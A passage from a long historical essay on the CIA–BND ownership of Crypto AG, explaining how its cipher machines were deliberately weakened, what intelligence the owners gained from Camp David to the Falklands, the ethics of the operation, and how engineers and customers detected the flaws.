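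The promise is true because 47 is a prime number. If k₁ of the pins on wheel 1 are active, with k₁ between 1 and 46, wheel 2 advances k₁ steps during each full turn of wheel 1. Since k₁ shares no factor with 47, wheel 2 returns to its starting position only after 47 such turns, or 47² letters. In that time, wheel 3 advances 47² − (47 − k₁)(47 − k₂) steps, where k₂ is the number of active pins on wheel 2. This number is never a multiple of 47, so wheel 3 returns to its starting position only after 47 repetitions of those 47² letters. The same reasoning applies to each remaining wheel, so the full cycle is 47⁶ = 10,779,215,329 letters for any pin settings in which no wheel has all its pins set alike.

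A customer's mathematician could have checked this proof and found it correct. But a keystream with a long cycle can still be easy to work out before it repeats.

Crypto Museum says that the NSA could predict the cycle but doesn't explain how. The published rule suggests some possible weaknesses. Wheel 1 moves regularly, so its pins repeat every 47 letters. Wheel 2's motion depends only on wheel 1, and wheel 3's only on the first two, so a codebreaker could solve the wheels in order instead of all at once. If half the pins are active, wheel 4 advances on seven letters out of eight and wheel 6 on 31 out of 32, which is close to the old regular stepping. These are inferences from the rule, and Jenks may have had a better method.

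The dates are also unclear. Crypto Museum dates Jenks's work on the CX-52M to 1965, but the instructions that describe it are from 1962. According to the same source, Hagelin exchanged Brazil's secure machines for a variant called the CX-52-M-27 around 1960. Either Jenks modified an earlier M version, or the modification was made before 1965.

### What a shift register gives away

Electronics let the NSA design the whole keystream generator. The simplest type, the shift register, shows why a keystream can look random yet be entirely predictable. The following example is not the algorithm of any Crypto AG machine.

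Take the toy register of four cells that starts at 1000 and keeps repeating 100010011010111. If s(n) is the nth bit of output, counting from 0, its rule is

s(n+4) = s(n+1) + s(n) (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. The fifteen bits contain eight 1s and seven 0s, as close to an even split as fifteen bits allow. If one writes them in a circle, there are eight runs of equal bits. Four have length one, two have length two, one has length three and one has length four, which is about what a fair coin would give. Every group of four bits except 0000 occurs exactly once.

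Now suppose a codebreaker knows that the register has four cells but not which cells it adds. The unknown rule is

s(n+4) = c₃s(n+3) + c₂s(n+2) + c₁s(n+1) + c₀s(n) (mod 2),

with each c equal to 0 or 1. The codebreaker has learned the first eight bits, 10001001. Each of the last four gives an equation:

- The fifth bit is 1, and the four bits before it are 1000, so c₀ = 1.
- The sixth bit is 0, and the four before it are 0001, so c₃ = 0.
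- The seventh bit is 0, and the four before it are 0010, so c₂ = 0.
- The eighth bit is 1, and the four before it are 0100, so c₁ = 1.

The codebreaker now has the whole rule and can compute every later bit. The same method recovers the rule of a register with L cells from 2L bits. With sixteen cells, 32 of the 65,535 bits are enough.

A codebreaker who knows or guesses part of a message can get those bits by subtracting that part from the encrypted text, which leaves the keystream. Codebreakers call this a known-plaintext attack. Parts of diplomatic telegrams are easy to guess because they use fixed forms of address and standard phrases, and an embassy may send home the full text of a note that another government already has.

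### From one register to the H-460

No competent designer would use a single register. Practical machines mixed the outputs of several, so the simple equations no longer held. But the mixing can introduce another flaw. For example, a machine might have three registers of 20 cells, each with a different rule, and at every step output whichever bit at least two of them produce. In the long run, the output contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but it matches the first register's bit three times out of four.

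The agreement lets a codebreaker attack the registers separately. The first has about a million possible starting positions. The codebreaker tries each against a few hundred known bits of keystream, and the right position stands out because it matches about 75 percent of them, while wrong ones match about half. Searching for all three registers this way takes roughly three million trials, compared with more than 10¹⁸ for trying every combination.

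Crypto Museum lists the H-460, Crypto AG's first electronic machine, among those that used linear shift registers. It cites a correlation attack on such ciphers that Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach published in 1989, and a 2018 talk in which Jaap van Tuyll, a former Dutch codebreaker, explained how well the method works. The NSA had designed the H-460's algorithm more than twenty years before the attack was published, so a customer evaluating the machine in 1970 had no such open literature to consult.

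Crypto Museum's *H-460* describes a machine whose first version had five circuit boards, each the electronic equivalent of one cipher wheel. Siemens's 1972 redesign replaced them with three. The user typed in a basic key of 25 letters and a message key of five. If every letter is allowed, there are 26²⁵ basic keys, more than 10³⁵, which is too many to try, then or now. But Jenks had arranged the registers so that the sequence appeared random while being more or less predictable to the NSA. The agency still had to build expensive special equipment to exploit this.

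By 1976 Italy and Egypt had noticed a problem with the algorithm. Dave Frasier, another NSA mathematician, designed a stronger replacement that could still be broken with more computing power. From 1977 each country got its own variant, hand-wired on a board and marked by an extra digit in the model number. The variants protected customers from their neighbours, but they also meant that testers could learn little about other countries' machines by testing one. The T-450, a teleprinter version with a similar algorithm, received the same type of fix in 1978, according to Crypto Museum's *T-450*.

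Some of the weaknesses came from Germany. Crypto Museum's *MCC-314* describes a device that encrypted many channels at once. The ZfCh designed the device's algorithm and built in a flaw so that the agency could read the traffic.

### Why statistical tests pass a bad cipher

A statistical test counts something in a stretch of keystream, such as 1s, pairs of bits or runs of each length, and compares the result with what a fair coin would produce. A bad result is a serious warning, but a keystream can pass and still contain patterns that the tester didn't think to count.

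The toy register above passes the common counts almost perfectly, because the mathematics of such registers guarantees an even spread. A keystream made from the binary digits of π, starting at the millionth, would also pass, but anyone who knew where it came from could write down the rest. Security depends on whether someone who knows the design can predict the next bit, and the tests cannot show this because they do not use the design.

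A customer might also change one letter of the key and check whether the output changes completely. A rigged machine can pass this test too, as the next example shows. Like the previous example, it is an illustration and not a Crypto AG algorithm.

Suppose a machine accepts a 64-bit key. Before it starts, it scrambles the key down to 40 bits and feeds them into an excellent generator. There are 2⁶⁴ keys that a user can enter, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but only 2⁴⁰ different keystreams, about 1.1 × 10¹². An attacker who can try a billion possibilities a second compares as follows:

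| What the attacker must search | Possibilities | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every 64-bit key | 2⁶⁴ | About 585 years |
| The 40 bits that matter | 2⁴⁰ | About 18 minutes |

A billion trials a second is a modern speed. At a million a second, the 40-bit search takes about 13 days, which an intelligence service might accept for an important target, and a search for the full-length key takes about 585,000 years. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search.

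Counting bits in the output will never reveal the missing 24 bits of key, because each keystream comes from an excellent generator. Changing one letter of the key gives a completely different keystream, as it should. The flaw shows only when two different keys produce the same keystream. With 2⁴⁰ keystreams in total, a tester would have to enter about 1.2 million random keys to have an even chance of seeing that happen, which is too many for anyone to type into a machine in an embassy.

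Someone who read the algorithm would see the scrambling step at once. But a designer can instead leave all 2⁶⁴ keystreams different and hide a mathematical shortcut between them and the key. Then there are no repeated keystreams to find, and someone reading the algorithm has to discover the shortcut.

### The HC-500 and its two repairs

In the HC-500 series, which replaced the H-460 from 1977, the algorithm was a program on a microprocessor, so Crypto AG could easily sell the same machine with different encryption. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-530* reports that the NSA's algorithm came in an unreadable version for NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland and a readable version for everyone else, though NATO membership did not protect every ally for long. A three-digit extension to the model number identified the version. A government that asked a well-protected customer about the HC-500 might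 therefore have heard sincere praise for a different algorithm from the one it would receive.

Jenks meant the original algorithm to last at least 20 years. In February 1979, less than two years after the launch, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company showed that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it. He had probably just attended a seminar by the American mathematician Martin Hellman. A hundred characters is only a sentence or two, though Crypto Museum calls the attack rather theoretical. By then the company had sold more than 1,700 of the machines.

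Frasier wrote a repair that defeated this attack. For the pocket-sized HC-520, it came as three memory chips, which a skilled engineer had to solder onto the processor board in place of the old ones. The NSA and the ZfCh both found the revised algorithm considerably harder to break, so the owners needed more computing time. Another Crypto AG engineer soon broke the repaired version as well.

Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician the services had recruited as the firm's scientific adviser, then developed a full replacement. Crypto AG released it in 1981 and put it in all new HC-500 machines. According to Crypto Museum, the replacement could withstand an advanced known-plaintext attack but was just as exploitable as before.

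A cipher can resist a known-plaintext attack in testing and still be readable by its designers. Resistance means that the testers, with the methods they have, can't recover the key from a stretch of keystream in a reasonable time. The designers may know of a relation that the testers overlooked, or they may have made the key just easy enough to recover that a supercomputer can do it and a customer's computer can't. The NSA had many Cray supercomputers. Until 1985 the ZfCh had none and, according to Crypto Museum, matched the NSA's results with cleverer programming, so computing power cannot have been the whole explanation.

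When customers or engineers found a flaw, the designers also learned which attacks the next algorithm had to withstand, which helped them hide its flaw better.

### A key inside the signal

All these weaknesses lie in the keystream or the choice of keys, but a voice encryptor can also leak the key through the signal that opens each call. One device must send this short signal so that the other can synchronise with it before they exchange speech. The signal normally includes a random-looking number that gives each call a different keystream. A designer could hide part of the secret key in that number, and an eavesdropper who knew the method could extract it. The speech encryption itself might still be strong, so tests of it would find nothing wrong.

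This idea might apply to Crypto AG's CSE-280, a digital voice encryptor that the Syrian army used. But Crypto Museum's account of its repair in 1976 mentions only a weak cryptologic that the ZfCh had inserted, not a key in the opening signal, so that part of the story remains unconfirmed.

### What outsiders have broken

Researchers have published attacks on the older mechanical machines in the journal *Cryptologia*. H. Paul Greenough described a known-plaintext attack on the C-52 in 1999. In 2002, Geoff Sullivan showed how to attack the CD-57 by hill climbing, in which a computer starts with a guess at the settings, changes it a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring the result closer to a solution. These attacks confirm that the models with regular stepping were breakable, but they can't show that the machines were deliberately rigged, because Hagelin's pre-war machines already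 stepped regularly, long before his first understanding with the Americans.

Crypto Museum considers it likely that Cuba could also break at least some traffic encrypted with the electronic H-460 from 1984. In July 1988 a Cuban major sent East Germany's Stasi an analysis of the machine, and the Cubans also shared their decryption software. If Crypto Museum is right, the other side in the Cold War was by then also exploiting the weakness that the NSA had built in for itself.

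A cipher machine can be broken even when its algorithm is sound. Iran bought the T-450 in 1983, and Iraq broke it almost immediately with help from the Soviet KGB. Crypto Museum explains that the Iranians had sent several messages with the same key. Subtracting one of these messages from another cancels the keystream and leaves a mixture of the two plaintexts, which a codebreaker can usually separate. This works whether or not the machine is rigged, so a government that learned of a leak could easily blame its own clerks.

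The algorithms are still largely unknown. In late 2025 Crypto Museum was asking readers for a detailed description of the cryptographic logic of the H-460 and the T-450. It owns an H-4605, but the board that holds the algorithm has hand-routed wires that are hard to trace. The HC-520 kept its program in memory chips, which a researcher with a surviving machine could in principle read out.

Until someone publishes such a reconstruction, outsiders can't measure how much key strength the NSA removed or how long it needed to decrypt a message. The secret histories identify the machines whose messages could be read, and flaws found by customers and engineers support these accounts for several models. No comparable check exists for Widman's 1981 algorithm, the best hidden of those described here.

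## What did the owners read, and how did they use it?

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, according to Crypto Museum. Without the operation, the share would have been 29 percent or less, according to an estimate from the time. The museum worked from the leaked papers, and these figures probably come from the CIA's history rather than the BND's, because they concern the NSA. If the figures are right, about half of what the NSA read (28 of every 57 messages) depended on Crypto AG.

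The museum also gives figures for different machines around 1980, in a passage that draws on the CIA's historian:

| Machines | Share of intercepted traffic the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin models, such as the M-209 and C-52 | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines that the owners had influenced | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag | 7% |

In 1969 the NSA doubted that owning the company would add much, and the figure for the older mechanical models suggests why. But customers were replacing those models with electronic ones, and Gretag's machines gave an idea of what would happen if nobody weakened the replacements. The comparison probably overstates what the operation achieved, since it assumes that every customer would otherwise have bought from the best independent competitor. Some would have bought worse machines or used good ones badly. The 29 percent estimate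 is a better guide because it covers all the traffic, though it is still the services' own guess.

Miller also reports from the histories that Crypto AG machines at times, including in the 1980s, accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. By the early 1980s, he reports, they supplied more than half of the intelligence from the agency's G group, which covered everywhere except the Soviet Union and Asia. Accounts based on the leak put the share of the BND's diplomatic reporting at about 90 percent. The BND had a smaller budget and fewer codebreakers, so a single source could more easily dominate its reports. The 57 percent is a share of messages intercepted, the 40 percent a share of messages decoded, and the 90 percent a share of finished reports. No one has published the counts behind these percentages.

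The people who compiled these numbers had reason to be proud of them. Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — "MINERVA A History"* (2020), a blog post that asks whether the CIA history might be disinformation, quotes a Swiss newspaper's source who claimed to have seen the history. The source said it was written like a cheap novel, with a striking number of exclamation marks. Officials have not disputed the document, so its style suggests an enthusiastic author more than a forger, though such an author might still have chosen the most impressive figures.

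### Iran, and the other readers

Iran produced by far the best intelligence, according to Crypto Museum, which says the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988 alone, or 80 to 90 percent of the country's traffic. Miller gives more than 19,000 for the whole of Iran's nearly eight-year war with Iraq. The museum's version implies that Iran sent about 60 messages a day. If the number covers the whole war, the NSA read only about seven a day, which seems low for a country with armies in the field and embassies abroad. The single year seems more likely, although neither source explains the difference.

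The Iranian messages gave American analysts material on Tehran's links to terrorism and its attempts to target dissidents. Miller adds that without the rigged machines the readable share would probably have fallen to single digits, close to the figure for Gretag. Around 1990 the other important targets were Egypt, Morocco, Iraq, Malaysia, Tunisia and Argentina. The Americans also read some governments' messages for information about their neighbours, such as Indonesian reports on events in the Philippines.

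The CIA's historian boasted that customers were paying to have their secrets read by "at least two (and possibly as many as five or six) foreign countries". The two owners broke codes separately. The NSA sent the ZfCh copies of the messages it intercepted, but the two agencies apparently did not share their decrypts. Over the years they taught some of their methods to Britain, Denmark, France, Israel, the Netherlands and Sweden, usually without revealing who owned the company. In 2020 the Dutch professor Bart Jacobs revealed that Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had their own secret signals intelligence alliance, Maximator, whose members also broke Hagelin ciphers. The papers list the United Nations among the company's customers and targets.

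### Camp David

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter mediated talks between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Israel had held Egyptian territory since the 1967 war, and the two governments deeply mistrusted each other. After twelve days the three leaders announced a plan for peace, and Egypt and Israel signed a treaty the following March.

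Sadat's delegation used Crypto AG equipment to write home, and Miller reports that the NSA secretly monitored these communications during the talks. A reader's comment on security expert Schneier's blog post *More on Crypto AG* (2020) quotes the Post's reporter as saying in a broadcast interview that the monitoring covered everything the Egyptians sent to Cairo. Swissinfo's *How manipulated Swiss tech shaped world politics* adds that the Americans could follow Egypt's dealings with its Arab allies. The CIA's historian says that reading Egypt's diplomatic correspondence during the negotiations was "priceless". He dates the negotiations to 1979, which may be a slip or may refer to the months of bargaining over the treaty.

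The owners could have lost this access. Egypt, which had already found the weakness in the H-460, complained about its T-450s as well in the autumn of 1978. According to Crypto Museum, Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know about the owners, had prepared changes that would have made the T-450 impenetrable. After a dispute inside the company, the Egyptians received the NSA's repair instead, which left their messages readable. No source connects this decision to the peace talks, but the complaint came when the treaty was under negotiation or about to be.

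A mediator who reads one side's messages can use them to favor the other. Suppose a seller will accept any price above 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100, so any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. An honest mediator has to work from what each side chooses to reveal. A mediator who has read the seller's letters knows that the seller will accept 65 and can present it as the buyer's final offer. If the seller agrees, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 35. The mediator could also use the letters more kindly, by warning the buyer that an offer of 55 will end the talks, but the seller can't tell which is happening.

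The exposure was also lopsided at Camp David, where Crypto AG gave the Americans a view of Egypt's private position but not of Israel's. Israel is not among the 62 customers that Miller found in the papers, but it does appear, with Britain, Sweden and Switzerland, among four countries that knew about the operation or received intelligence from it. Nobody has published evidence that Carter showed Begin the Egyptian messages, and the Americans might have learned Israel's intentions by other means. Richard Aldrich, a historian of intelligence, told Swissinfo that Carter was playing poker "but could see all the cards", though the published evidence shows only that he could see Egypt's.

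Carter has a reasonable defence. Sadat knew that the United States was Israel's closest supporter and had its own aims in the region, so he was not relying on a disinterested judge. Mediators also routinely use what each side tells them in confidence to shape a proposal. However, Sadat had not chosen to share his telegrams to Cairo, as he could with anything he told Carter in private.

The peace between Egypt and Israel has lasted more than four decades, which answers part of the objection. Egypt would have had good reason to abandon terms it found intolerable, and if the intercepts helped Carter keep the talks alive, Egyptians benefited too. But in the example above, 65 is also a stable agreement, because both sides prefer it to nothing. A settlement can last even if it is much better for one side than for the other. To find out whether Carter's knowledge tilted the terms, historians would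 have to compare the decrypted messages with his successive drafts, and the messages are still secret. The same difficulty would arise with an AI broker, which would learn both sides' limits as part of its job.

### The hostage talks

A year after mediating at Camp David, the United States became a party to a dispute that Algeria mediated. Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and held 52 Americans for 444 days. Algeria carried messages between the two governments, and Carter publicly thanked the Algerians for mediating fairly when the hostages came home in January 1981. Both Iran and Algeria used Crypto AG machines, so the United States could read the messages of both its opponent and the mediator. According to Swissinfo, the CIA's historian counted the Algerian traffic among the operation's most important advantages.

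Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, told Miller that Carter regularly phoned to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest message, and that he could answer about 85 percent of the time. Inman was recalling this forty years later, and the figure is a share of Carter's questions, not of Iran's messages. Carter often knew what the Iranians were thinking, but the hostage crisis still lasted more than a year, which shows how little such knowledge can achieve on its own.

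The intercepts sometimes implicated people with ties to the US government. Libyan messages indicated that the president's brother, Billy Carter, was promoting Libya's interests and was on Muammar Gaddafi's payroll. Inman passed this to the Justice Department, and the FBI opened an investigation. Billy Carter falsely denied taking payments. Prosecutors did not charge him, and he agreed to register as a foreign agent.

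### The Falklands, Berlin and Panama

In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought a ten-week war over the Falkland Islands. The CIA's historian writes that the United States used Argentina's reliance on Crypto AG to supply Britain with intelligence, but doesn't detail what Britain received. Crypto Museum says the NSA refused to help and the Dutch Navy helped instead. The Dutch could decipher traffic from both Crypto AG equipment and voice scramblers made by another company, Datotek. They explained how to GCHQ, which then broke the Argentine ciphers itself. Both accounts could be true if the Americans gave Britain some finished reports but did not share their methods.

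Neither account establishes how much the rigged algorithms mattered to the war. The Argentine forces had digital HC-500 machines, but they also used two inherently insecure analogue voice scramblers. Argentina concluded afterwards that someone had been reading its messages, and it confronted the company. No published document links a particular British decision to a particular Argentine message.

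The 1986 case is much better documented, because President Ronald Reagan described the evidence on television. That April, a bomb in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American troops, killed two US soldiers and a Turkish woman. Ten days later Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya and told Americans that the evidence of Libyan guilt was "direct", "precise" and "irrefutable". He said Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack a week beforehand and had reported its success to Tripoli the next day.

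Anyone who listened could work out that the Americans were reading Libyan diplomatic messages. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines and became more worried about its own, though Miller notes that it did not act on the suspicion for another six years. Libya also bought some equipment from Gretag, so being a Crypto AG customer does not prove that it sent these messages on Crypto AG machines, and that claim depends on the CIA's history.

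In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama to arrest its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who took refuge in the Vatican's embassy. The Americans got their first indication of where he was by reading the embassy's messages to Rome, which were enciphered on a Crypto AG machine. Noriega surrendered after ten days. The Vatican was not a party to the conflict, and its messages were valuable only because he was in its embassy.

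### Suez and the war of 1967

Some accounts credit the operation with more than the evidence supports. Dobson and her colleagues list the Suez crisis of 1956 among the events that Crypto AG traffic affected, and popular histories add the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Both events happened before the CIA and the BND owned the company.

The Americans may well have read Egyptian messages in 1956. But they could break the older Hagelin machines without any secret arrangement, so the operation can have contributed at most Hagelin's promise to withhold better models. The claim about 1967 has a similar problem. According to Miller, the H-460 was only just appearing that year, and Crypto Museum dates its release to 1970, so armies and embassies would have been using mechanical machines in June 1967. A historian would need a decrypted message, or at least a reference to one in the leaked histories, to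 count either event as a result of the operation.

Even for the later crises, the histories mostly describe the intelligence in broad terms and rarely explain how anyone used it. As a result, there is usually stronger evidence that the owners could read a government's messages than that reading them changed an outcome.

### Was it justified?

Inman told Miller that he had no qualms about the operation, because it was a very valuable source on large parts of the world that mattered to American policymakers. The CIA's historian went further and said it helped win the Cold War. That claim is hard to assess, since neither the Soviet Union nor China used the machines. Inman's narrower argument is stronger, because the Americans learned about hostage-takers, a terrorist attack and the plans of hostile governments without invading anyone or putting agents in danger.

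Melina Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon: Germany as an intelligence 'Great Power'?*, notes in the operation's favour that it targeted the messages of states, whereas the NSA programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 also collected those of ordinary citizens. Governments know that they spy on one another. But Dobson also points out that the operation was so secret that hardly anyone could hold its managers to account, and that German intelligence chiefs continued it despite repeatedly voicing moral doubts. She assesses it with a framework by David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, and the scholar Mark Phythian, who adapt the tests for a just war to spying. Their tests include whether the cause is good enough, the harm is proportionate and a proper authority has approved the operation.

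Crypto AG does best on these tests when the target is a government like Iran's during the hostage crisis, and worse when it is Ireland or Italy, which threatened neither owner. A defender could reply that allies also keep dangerous secrets, and that Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. In 2013, after news that the NSA had tapped her phone, Chancellor Angela Merkel said that spying among friends simply wasn't done, although Germany had helped spy on friendly governments for more than twenty years.

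The targets were also mostly poorer and weaker states. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, call signals intelligence against such countries "information imperialism" and place it alongside the coups and covert interventions of the Cold War. The machines these governments had bought for protection exposed them. Spörndli, who spent 16 years at the company, sometimes told himself that it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were saying to each other. He later called this "a cheap self-excuse". His colleagues in sales took greater risks than he did, because they carried equipment into dictatorships without knowing it was rigged.

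Argentina's military government, which ruled from 1976 to 1983, was one of those dictatorships. It abducted and murdered its opponents, throwing some of them alive from aircraft over the sea. Estimates of the dead range from about 9,000 to 30,000. According to Swissinfo, the rigged machines let the CIA and the BND learn of these crimes first-hand. Aldrich thinks the CIA papers probably contain a fuller admission of how much Western governments knew than any earlier source. The histories largely do not address what the two services did about it.

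Defenders of the silence usually argue that public protest would have revealed the source. This is a serious argument, since Reagan's speech did alarm Iran. But Washington took that risk in the speech, when the victims were American soldiers. Officials also had quieter options, such as pressing the junta privately or warning someone in danger, and nobody has shown whether the Americans or Germans tried them.

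One of the attacks took place in Washington, where a car bomb killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his 25-year-old colleague Ronni Moffitt on 21 September 1976. Kornbluh connects the murders to Operation Condor, an alliance of South American secret police services that hunted opponents across borders, and writes that the rigged machines allowed the CIA to monitor the alliance. He argues that the intercepts may explain why American officials failed to prevent the bombing, though he does not claim that the agency read about it in advance. More than a year after the murders, the Justice Department's prosecutor, Eugene Propper, complained in a classified memorandum that the NSA resisted helping his investigation.

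Kornbluh wants the CIA and the NSA to declassify the intercepts by subject, giving priority to human rights cases. Some intercepts could serve as evidence in trials in Argentina and Chile, and families might learn from others what happened to relatives who disappeared.

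## Who found out, and why did most customers keep buying?

Crypto AG's engineers were in the best position to see that something was wrong with its machines. They designed strong algorithms, but managers told them to use different ones from outside the company. According to Crypto Museum, the engineers could usually tell that the outside algorithm was weaker. By the early 1980s, at least eight governments had also had problems with weak encryption: Italy, Egypt, Austria, Yugoslavia, Syria, Argentina, South Africa and Chile. Newspapers published much of the story in 1995 and 1996, but the operation continued until 2018.

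### The engineers

Peter Frutiger ran the research department until 1977. When a customer found a weak algorithm, he wanted to replace it with a strong one, but the owners could not allow that.

Frutiger's last repair was for the Syrian army, which had discovered the weak algorithm in its CSE-280 voice encryptors. Miller reports that Frutiger made several trips to Damascus to deal with complaints, and apparently fixed the equipment without permission from headquarters. The NSA complained when it could no longer read Syrian messages. Crypto AG's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger on 10 March 1977.

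Neither American agency wanted Frutiger to leave. The NSA feared what a disaffected former employee might reveal, and tried to find him another job without his knowledge. The CIA was angry that Wagner had not kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet. Their reaction counts against Frutiger's later claim that he resigned for reasons of conscience, because the agencies would hardly have blamed Wagner for a resignation. But the repairs in Damascus would also fit his story if he had known about the rigging and no longer wanted to take part.

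In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had worked on radio astronomy at the University of Maryland. NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, began testing the company's machines. Spörndli broke the HC-500 algorithm in 1979, and Caflisch then broke the NSA's repaired version. Spörndli told Miller that they followed the internal operations and examined how each step depended on the others, and that the algorithms "always looked fishy".

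Caflisch also designed her own algorithm for a data encryptor, the HC-740, and the NSA could not break it. The machine was already in production when the agency found out in late 1978. The NSA quickly developed a replacement chip that let it read messages encrypted on the HC-740, but the factory had already built 50 units with Caflisch's algorithm. The company sold those to banks to keep them away from foreign governments, and put the rigged algorithm in the rest.

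Caflisch and Spörndli could not tell from any of this who owned the company. They could see that an algorithm was weak and that managers did not want it improved, but the German restrictions that the researchers already suspected would also have explained this. "Not all questions appeared to be welcome," Caflisch told Miller. She said employees had to either leave or accept the situation in a certain way. She stayed until 1995 and left partly because of her doubts.

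### Widman's two audiences

Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the services recruited in 1979, could fend off angry customers and suspicious colleagues, which Frutiger's immediate successors could not. The CIA history credits him with "a technical prominence that no one in CAG [Crypto AG] could challenge" and calls him the "irreplaceable man".

Every six weeks Widman left Zug to meet secretly with specialists from the NSA and the ZfCh. They agreed on changes and worked out new encryption schemes, and he then gave the designs to Crypto AG's engineers. The engineers had resisted algorithms from outsiders they did not know, but they found it harder to argue with a respected professor in their own building. Widman also rewrote strong algorithms that his colleagues had designed before he arrived, and Crypto Museum calls explaining the changes to them the most demanding part of his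 job.

According to the BND's history, the partners adopted two rules for rigged algorithms at about this time. The weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found it anyway, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". Under the second rule, the designers prepared an innocent explanation along with the flaw, and Widman would give it to customers.

Widman refused to make readable equipment for certain customers and insisted on sharing the operation's technical secrets with Swedish signals intelligence. He told American officials that he saw himself as "engaged in a critical struggle for the benefit of Western intelligence". Most of the executives who knew the secret took only their salaries, but Widman also received covert pay, which the CIA substantially increased as he approached retirement. After the Germans left, he worried about what a single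 owner would do, because he thought the two partners had kept each other honest. He retired in January 1995.

### What happened to customers who complained

The quality of a customer's evidence mattered less than who handled the complaint:

| Customer | What it had found | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Egypt, 1976 | A weakness in the H-460 | Wagner | A stronger algorithm that the NSA could still read |
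| Syria, 1976 | A weakness in the CSE-280 | Frutiger | A secure algorithm |
| Austria and Yugoslavia, 1974 or 1978 | A way to break the MCC-314 | Company engineers | A repair that the NSA had not designed |
| Egypt, 1978 | Suspected weakness in the T-450 | Spörndli, whom managers overruled | A repair that the NSA could still read |
| Argentina, 1979 | A weakness in the HC-500 series | Wagner | A repair that the NSA could still read |
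| Chile, early 1980s | Suspected weakness in its machines | Widman | The promise of an exclusive algorithm |
| Argentina, 1982 | Signs that Britain had read its messages | Widman | An explanation |

Yugoslavia had the best evidence. In late November 1978, two Crypto AG employees who did not know who owned the company visited Belgrade, where their hosts showed them how to break the MCC-314. A few weeks later, two NSA specialists flew to Frankfurt with a fix and were shocked to learn that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own. Crypto Museum does not describe the engineers' fix, but the specialists' reaction suggests that it was secure.

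The museum's dates conflict here. Elsewhere on the same page, it dates Frutiger's repair of the MCC-314 to 1974, after the Austrians and Yugoslavs had found its weakness. He had left by 1978, so either there were two repairs or one of the dates is wrong. Either way, a customer with a working attack reached engineers who wanted to fix the problem, and the engineers acted before the owners could stop them.

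A good repair protected only one type of equipment. Syria and Yugoslavia are both on the list of Crypto AG users whose traffic the NSA was targeting in the late 1980s, so both still used the company's machines about ten years after finding that it had sold them a weak one. The list doesn't show how much of their traffic the agency could read.

### Argentina, Chile and Egypt

In June 1979, four months after Spörndli had warned his employer, the Argentine navy found the same weakness in the HC-500 series. The CIA suspected that Frutiger had tipped off the navy, but never proved it. The navy summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires to explain. Wagner feared that the military government would throw him from an aircraft, as it did its opponents. He immediately offered the repair that the NSA had prepared, and the Argentines accepted it.

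The pocket-sized HC-520 was selling well in South America, and a government that knew how to break it could read its neighbours' messages. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines mainly wanted that ability, along with a promise that Crypto AG would not tell the neighbours about the flaw. Argentina had caught the company selling a weak machine, but it now had its own reason to keep the flaw secret.

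When Argentina confronted the company again after the Falklands War, Widman went to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler, and that their HC-500 machines were unbreakable. Anyone who checked the claim about the scrambler would have confirmed it, but the claim about the HC-500 was false. The Argentines argued with him for a long time, then accepted his explanation. The CIA history says that they "swallowed hard, but kept buying CAG equipment".

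Widman also openly discussed the faults of the original HC-500 algorithm with customers. He pointed out, truthfully, that it existed before he joined the firm, and promised to correct it. When Chile complained and threatened to buy from Datotek, an American manufacturer, he replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He was confident because he knew the NSA would back him up. He also offered the Chileans an algorithm made only for them, and they remained customers.

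Widman also used such conversations to learn how much a customer knew. The Chileans worried him because he thought they were very close to breaking their own machines. The Egyptians worried him less. When he asked what was wrong with their equipment, they criticised features that had nothing to do with security, so he concluded that they were only guessing that something was wrong. They were right, and he couldn't talk them out of it. Egypt eventually bought from an Austrian firm, Mils Elektronik, which was also under the BND's control.

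### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Iran was one of Crypto AG's most loyal customers both before and after the 1979 revolution. Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, had travelled there for years. Iranian officials questioned him at length in 1986, after President Reagan's speech about Libya, but let him go. On 14 March 1992 he flew to Tehran again for a six-day visit. Der Spiegel's 1996 investigation *Wer ist der befugte Vierte?* ("Who is the authorised fourth?") dates his arrest to 18 March. The Iranians also held the owner of Crypto AG's local distributor, the owner's brother-in-law, and an Iranian officer.

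Iran may not have arrested him because of the machines. The official grounds were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol, and Crypto Museum writes that Iran never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA concluded that Iran probably wanted to exchange him for an Iranian whom the Swiss had recently arrested over the murder in France of Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister. But Der Spiegel reports that during his nine and a half months in solitary confinement, interrogators repeatedly asked him to whom he had betrayed Tehran's codes and Libya's keys. Iran may have wanted a Swiss prisoner to exchange and chosen one it also wanted to question.

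In September Iran set bail at $1 million. (Der Spiegel gives about a million marks, roughly two-thirds as much.) Crypto AG could not raise the money, so the BND offered to provide it if the CIA paid half. The CIA agreed on 6 October, but the White House overruled it the next day, and the BND paid the full amount. Bühler landed in Zurich on 5 January 1993.

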